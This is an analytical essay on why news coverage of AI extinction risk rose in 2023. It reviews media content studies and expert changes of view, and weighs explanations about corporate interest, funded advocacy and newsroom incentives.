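Ryazanov and colleagues measured the change in AI coverage across 18 popular news sites, including the BBC, Fox News, the *Daily Mail* and *The Times of India*. They compared 5,846 articles from the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. The average number of AI articles rose from 132 a month to 842. In their abstract they call this a tenfold increase, but it is an increase of about 6.4 times. The averages are consistent with their total, since six months at each rate gives almost exactly that number of articles.

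They also counted articles with danger language, meaning sentences about AI that contained words for risk, warning, attack, theft and the like. The share of articles with such language rose from 37.7 percent before ChatGPT to 44.8 percent after. Multiplying these shares by the monthly averages gives about 50 such articles a month before and about 377 after. If the share had stayed at 37.7 percent, the number would still have reached about 317, so more than four-fifths of the increase came from the greater volume of AI news.

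Danger language can appear in a story about AI catching thieves, so two coders also classified sentences by hand, each taking 200 randomly chosen danger sentences from before the release and 200 from after it.

| What the sentence was about | Before (coder 1 / coder 2) | After (coder 1 / coder 2) |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a source of danger, all kinds | 70 / 62 | 128 / 135 |
| Broad or unspecified threats | 26 / 32 | 56 / 61 |
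| Extinction or danger to humanity | 23 / 21 | 33 / 35 |
| Crime and cheating | 9 / 4 | 17 / 16 |
| Jobs | 6 / 5 | 11 / 16 |
| Specific reported cases | 6 / 0 | 11 / 7 |

AI was the source of danger in about a third of the sentences before ChatGPT and about two-thirds afterwards. Unspecified threats seem to have contributed more to this rise than particular uses of AI, such as fraud and abuse, although Ryazanov and colleagues rank them the other way round. In their counts, unspecified threats roughly doubled, adding about 30 sentences for each coder, while crime and cheating added 8 for one coder and 12 for the other. A typical new sentence about danger referred vaguely to "AI risks", which could mean anything from cheating in exams to extinction.

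Sentences about extinction or danger to humanity rose from about 11 to 17 percent of the sample, though with samples this small, some of that difference could be chance. Among sentences that presented AI as a danger, their share fell from about a third to about a quarter because other worries grew faster. But danger language as a whole became more than nine times as frequent, so if the samples are representative, mentions of extinction probably increased more than tenfold.

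A second measure supports the same conclusion. The number of articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence (AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people can) rose from 15 to 100, but their share of AI articles stayed at about 1.9 percent. The study ended on 31 May, the day after the extinction statement, so it missed nearly all of the reporting that followed.

The 18 sites did not include subscription newspapers. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (Sanguinetti and Palomo, 2024) partly fills that gap by examining AI headlines from ten American and European newspapers, including the *New York Times* and *Le Monde*. The study found 273 headlines in the six months before ChatGPT's release and 1,409 in the six months after. Headlines became more negative, but positive ones still outnumbered negative ones.

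Sanguinetti and Palomo also built an index of "AI anxiety" in headlines, which rose by 61 percent in regional newspapers but fell by 7 percent in national ones. The index measures how editors wrote headlines more than how seriously they took extinction, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that national papers became calmer about it. It combines nine features of a headline, including question marks, future tenses and whether AI is the subject of the verb, and it counts the names of people and organisations as signs of less anxiety. A headline that named Hinton would therefore score lower than one that attributed the same warning to an unnamed expert.

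### How large a part of AI news was extinction?

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, give the most direct estimate of existential risk's share of AI coverage. They collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published from January 2022 to October 2024 by outlets in 27 countries. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify the articles that described harms and categorise those harms. Of the 16,312 articles that reported harms, 7.24 percent raised existential risk, which they defined as human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. That is about 1,180 articles, or 2.8 percent of all the articles collected. Societal risks, such as job losses and political deception, appeared in 50.6 percent of the articles on harms, and legal and rights-related risks, such as privacy violations and discrimination, appeared in 32.9 percent.

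The researchers compared the model's labels with their own on 1,060 descriptions of harms, 38 of which concerned existential risk. The model correctly identified 95 percent of those 38, but a quarter of the descriptions it labelled as existential belonged in other categories. If it made errors at the same rate throughout, the true share would be closer to 6 percent than to 7. The instructions they printed for the model also contain a mistake: the definition of "existential threats" is about unequal access to AI, apparently copied from the category above. The results on the 38 examples suggest that the model mostly relied on the category's name, but that is a small sample.

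The period is a bigger problem for judging 2023, because it covers almost three years and Allaham and colleagues did not publish a figure for each one. The share might have risen sharply around the extinction statement and then dropped, and the average would not show it. They also retrieved only about a quarter of the articles they identified, partly because of paywalls, so essays like the one in the *Financial Times* are probably underrepresented.

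Existential risk appeared in 9.1 percent of the articles on harms from right-leaning outlets and 6.8 percent of those from left-leaning ones. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a later study of six countries, found a similar difference in the United States. When right-leaning outlets wrote about failures of AI safety, they concentrated on mass harm, extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning ones wrote more about unreliable systems, such as chatbots whose safeguards were easy to break. The researchers illustrated this contrast with quotations but did not count how often each kind of story appeared.

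## How commentators explained the change

Commentators began explaining the new coverage while it was still appearing. A good explanation has to show why the coverage changed when it did, since the Future of Life Institute, worried physicists and alarming headlines all existed in 2015. It also has to account for why reporters who had once quoted Musk now quoted Hinton. Growth in AI news produced most of the extra articles with danger language in early 2023, but it does not explain this change in sources.

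### ChatGPT made AI visible

In June 2023 Will Douglas Heaven, a journalist at MIT Technology Review, asked AI experts why so many people had started to take the risk of extinction from AI seriously. Low (2023) reposted his article, *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*, on a blog as *The Reason Extinction Risk Has Become AI's Biggest Meme*. François Chollet, an AI researcher at Google, told Heaven that AI had become a popular subject "all of a sudden", and that people took the jump in its abilities as a sign of more jumps to come. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, thought that chatting with a machine made it seem human-like, which made bigger claims about it easier to believe, though she considered those claims baseless.

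The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University used databases of online and television news to see when coverage of ChatGPT rose. CJR's *How the media is covering ChatGPT* reported that more than a million people were using the chatbot within days of its release, but online coverage took off only in January and February 2023. In that period, BuzzFeed announced that it would use ChatGPT to produce content, Microsoft built a version into its search engine Bing, and Google announced a rival, Bard. The business channel CNBC gave ChatGPT more airtime than any other station in the comparison. Competition between large companies may therefore have done as much as the chatbot itself to make AI a daily news story.

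Extinction became a major story even later, from late March. Visibility alone doesn't explain this second delay, since a popular chatbot could just as easily have led only to stories about homework and jobs. CNN and Fox News ran many such stories, and one Fox host mainly complained that ChatGPT was a "woke superweapon".

Studies that compare coverage before and after ChatGPT's release cannot establish whether ChatGPT caused the change. GPT-4's release, the pause letter and Hinton's resignation all came in the same six months as the chatbot's early success, so a simple comparison cannot separate their effects from ChatGPT's. Articles on existential risk had also been increasing since about 2017. ChatGPT is a good explanation for the amount of AI news, but a weaker one for what journalists wrote about extinction.

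### AI experts started giving the warnings

Heaven noted that the celebrities who had raised the alarm in the 2010s, such as Hawking, Musk and Martin Rees, "weren't AI experts". By 2023, AI experts had joined them. Jenna Burrell, research director at the institute Data & Society, told Heaven that the chorus of concern had "simply gotten too loud to be ignored". This explanation depends on reporters judging a warning partly by who gives it, and on some experts really having changed their minds.

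Heaven's contrast is slightly oversimplified. Stuart Russell was already a leading AI researcher in 2014, when he co-wrote the *Independent* article whose headline named only Hawking. Reporters could have built the story around him but didn't. In 2023 they had many more experts to choose from, and some had publicly reversed their position, which was itself newsworthy.

Yoshua Bengio is the best-documented example. In 2015 he worried about fear-mongering, and in May 2023 he signed the extinction statement. Bengio writes in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he had read a draft of Russell's 2019 book on the control of AI and followed the argument. But he thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, so the danger did not seem relevant to his own work.

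When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, its command of language had impressed him. GPT-4 then showed progress in deliberate reasoning, which he had spent years trying to build into neural networks. He was worried because this progress had probably come from more computing power and more or better data, without a fundamentally new design. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 percent confidence.

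Bengio also accepted Hinton's argument that a machine with human-level intelligence would soon surpass us. Computers can copy what they have learned to one another very quickly, while people pass on knowledge by talking, at about 39 bits a second. Bengio had known the case for worrying about control for four years, and the biggest change was in how much time he thought was left.

Other evidence supports this account, although people often make their changes of opinion sound neater than they were. Matuschak, in *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk*, quotes Bengio as saying on 5 April 2023 that he probably would not have signed the pause letter a year earlier. Bengio attributed this to an "unexpected acceleration". Time's *Yoshua Bengio* reports that he had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT and took all winter and much of the spring to adjust. So ChatGPT may have affected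 the coverage indirectly, by alarming experts whom journalists then quoted.

Quoting experts did not guarantee accurate reporting. On 31 May the BBC ran a headline saying that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. Bengio says he never told the BBC or anyone else that. He had said the situation was "challenging, emotionally speaking" for people who had built their careers on the belief that AI would do good.

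Yann LeCun is a counterexample. He had seen the same systems as Hinton and Bengio, with whom he shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour. In 2015 he stressed how hard human-level AI would be to create, and in June 2023, as Meta's chief AI scientist, he called the talk of doom "preposterously ridiculous". Andrew Ng, another prominent researcher, changed his view only partly. In 2015 he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2023 he told Heaven that he was "keeping an open mind" but still struggled to see how AI could cause extinction.

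Expert opinion had split, and editors still had to decide how much weight to give each side. Price (2023), who co-founded the Cambridge centre that studies existential risks, argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that a split is reason enough to take the warnings seriously, because the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. His principle is about how editors should treat the warnings, so it doesn't explain why coverage changed.

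### The warnings served AI companies

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio listed commercial interests among the possible reasons why experts disagree. LeCun worked for a company that was selling AI, so this could count against him. But many critics thought commercial interests explained the warnings. A June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which Price quotes, said that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms because "it encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry".

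This charge combines two claims. One is that fear is good advertising. As Chollet told Heaven, "If you want people to think what you're working on is powerful", it helps to make them fear it. The other is that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI is already doing. Burrell suspected that the threat of real regulation had pushed companies to take a position, and that they found it convenient to discuss a danger that had clearly not happened yet. Scientific American published a harsher accusation, that corporate laboratories were using pseudoscientific reports to turn regulators' attention to "imaginary scenarios".

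*How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), an article for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, gives the most detailed version. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies exaggerate a future harm so that present ones look small, whereas tobacco companies fought regulation by casting doubt on evidence of harm. In early 2023, while European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and discussing discrimination and deepfakes, Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new models, which none of them observed. That September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement in a speech and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed.

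The sequence is suggestive, but it doesn't show what anyone intended. Kayser-Bril thinks a secret plan unlikely and supposes that executives simply noticed how well the story worked. The Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were only two of its hundreds of signatories. Kayser-Bril says that these two published it, which presents the statement as the companies' own and makes his case look stronger than it is.

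Most heads of the largest technology companies did not promote the story, though one would expect them to if it served the whole industry. Microsoft's Satya Nadella told *WIRED* in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, or arriving fast. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, told *The New Yorker* that the technology was no different from a microwave oven.

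This reply is stronger against the idea of an industry-wide strategy than against the claim that some companies benefited. OODA Loop carried a newsletter item from the same period that said influential people at Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had "gone all in" on warning of extreme risks, while Meta dismissed those risks. Microsoft's technology chief signed the extinction statement. A young laboratory that needed investors also had more to gain from seeming powerful than an established firm such as Nvidia did.

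The distraction claim is easier to test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, run between February and June 2024. Participants were American in the first and third experiments, and half American and half British in the second. Some read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated various outcomes of AI.

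The table gives the estimated effect of the existential-risk headlines on those ratings. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
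| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently make them less worried about present harms. In the second study, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third study. Participants in the third study also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

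Participants could rate one danger higher without rating another lower. Critics mostly worry about front pages, budgets and legislators' time, which are more limited. The evidence on those is mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, but at the British AI summit a few days later, only one of the four discussions of risk focused on harm to society, such as threats to democracy and equality. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) adds that people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction support many of the same policies, which makes it less obvious that attention to one concern must take attention from the other.

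The accusation of self-interest returned in September 2026, when the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Olson (2026) wrote in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that few people trusted the industry or the safety advocates who came from inside it. Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that David Sacks, a White House adviser, suggested someone had "orchestrated" an Anthropic researcher's resignation, which set off the debate.

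Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for strict limits on the same day in December, according to VandeHei and Allen's Axios column *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted compulsory risk assessments, outside audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next one. Sacks called this regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the companies they should restrain, according to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of the column, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

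Kayser-Bril and Sacks both say that warnings serve the companies. Kayser-Bril thinks they help companies avoid strict rules, while Sacks thinks they help companies obtain rules that burden competitors. Each could be right about a different company or a different year. But if both weak and strong regulation count as proof that the warnings were self-serving, no outcome could count against the charge.

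### Funded advocates pushed the subject into the news

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how the media cover technology, attributes the "AI panic" to two overlapping movements. Effective altruists try to direct money where it will do the most good. Rationalists, who gathered around Yudkowsky's writing and the forum LessWrong, try to improve how people reason. Weiss-Blatt writes in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* that three rich donors, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, made possible hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI. Reporters quoted people from this network without saying who paid for it, so readers could not judge how independent the warnings were.

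The Future of Life Institute received a cryptocurrency donation worth more than half a billion dollars in 2021. In the same year, according to Salon (2024), Tallinn put $25 million into Anthropic and led a funding round worth $124 million. One of the movement's main donors was therefore also helping to start an AI laboratory, which makes it hard to separate the influence of advocates from that of companies.

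Funding does not explain the timing well. The institute was rich for more than a year before its warnings dominated the news. The effective altruism movement lost a major donor and much of its reputation just before the coverage surged, when Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022. Even Fast Company Middle East's unfriendly account describes ChatGPT's arrival that month as an "incredible opportunity" for effective altruists to recover. Money probably helped them use it, because the institute already had the staff and contacts to organise a large open letter within weeks of GPT-4's release.

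Some rationalists claim a deeper influence. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in 2024 that the forum's ideas had "clearly" and heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. His examples included Shane Legg of DeepMind, an early contributor to the forum, and Musk, whom *Superintelligence* had strongly influenced. If he is right, the movement spent years shaping the views of people whom reporters would later quote, and a record of its 2023 spending would miss most of its effect. Weiss-Blatt cites Habryka's post as evidence of a troubling influence. But Habryka has an obvious reason to exaggerate his forum's importance, and his examples are company leaders, not editors.

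Other campaigners were less impressed with their results. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) concluded in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages centred on existential risk "have not produced sustained mobilization". They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommended talking about jobs, relationships and mental health. In March 2026 a Canadian research centre, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, recalled in *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* that after 2023 people had begun using AI for work and to plan children's parties, and "just stopped talking about the end of the world". Organised advocacy did not hold the public's attention, though it may well have increased it for a few months in 2023.

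### Newsrooms prefer fear and drama

Whittaker told Heaven that "ghost stories are contagious" and that it is exciting to be afraid. If readers enjoy fear, newsrooms have a reason to publish frightening stories. The technology reporter Paris Martineau told CJR that falling advertising revenue, smaller staffs and the need for web traffic all encouraged "breathless" stories.

Weiss-Blatt's article gives some readership figures. Ian Hogarth said his *Financial Times* essay on "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the paper's website the day it appeared. Steve Rose of *The Guardian* reported that his article on worst-case scenarios for AI had drawn five times as many readers as its companion on best-case scenarios. Rose's figure is more useful because it compares two articles from the same paper on the same subject. But it covers only one pair of articles, and both writers were reporting on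 the success of their own work.

Fear does not always dominate AI coverage, however. In Nieman Lab's *How uncritical news coverage feeds the AI hype machine* (2024), Rasmus Kleis Nielsen of the Reuters Institute at Oxford describes a 2018 British study that traced nearly 60 percent of AI articles to companies' products, initiatives or announcements, and a review of 30 studies that found coverage "largely positive". Most of this research predates ChatGPT. A study of British headlines from early 2023 found a gloomier tone. Weiss-Blatt notes that only 13 percent of the headlines concerned helpful or otherwise positive uses, while Nielsen, citing the same study, emphasises that they swung between promise and danger.

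That swing fits a preference for drama better than a preference for fear. João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen examined AI coverage in the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that they found the newspapers presented AI's impact as unavoidable but its course as undecided, with governments, companies, experts and citizens fighting over it. All three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. Magalhães still criticized the journalists for treating AI as inevitable, which he argued had served the big technology companies and neglected people who wanted to resist it.

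The material available to reporters changed between 2014 and 2023. Newsrooms liked frightening stories in 2015 too, so that habit alone can't explain why the coverage changed. In 2014 a reporter looking for drama had a celebrity's remark about demons and a machine that nobody could try, which a film still or a joke could easily liven up. By 2023 the same reporter could write about inventors who regretted their work, companies that raced each other while asking for rules, and a product that many readers had used that week. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who are critical of the warnings, make the related claim that drastic scenarios attract the media and that eminent scientists give them legitimacy. It is harder to say whether readers' appetite for such scenarios had also grown, because the readership figures that Weiss-Blatt collected all date from 2023.
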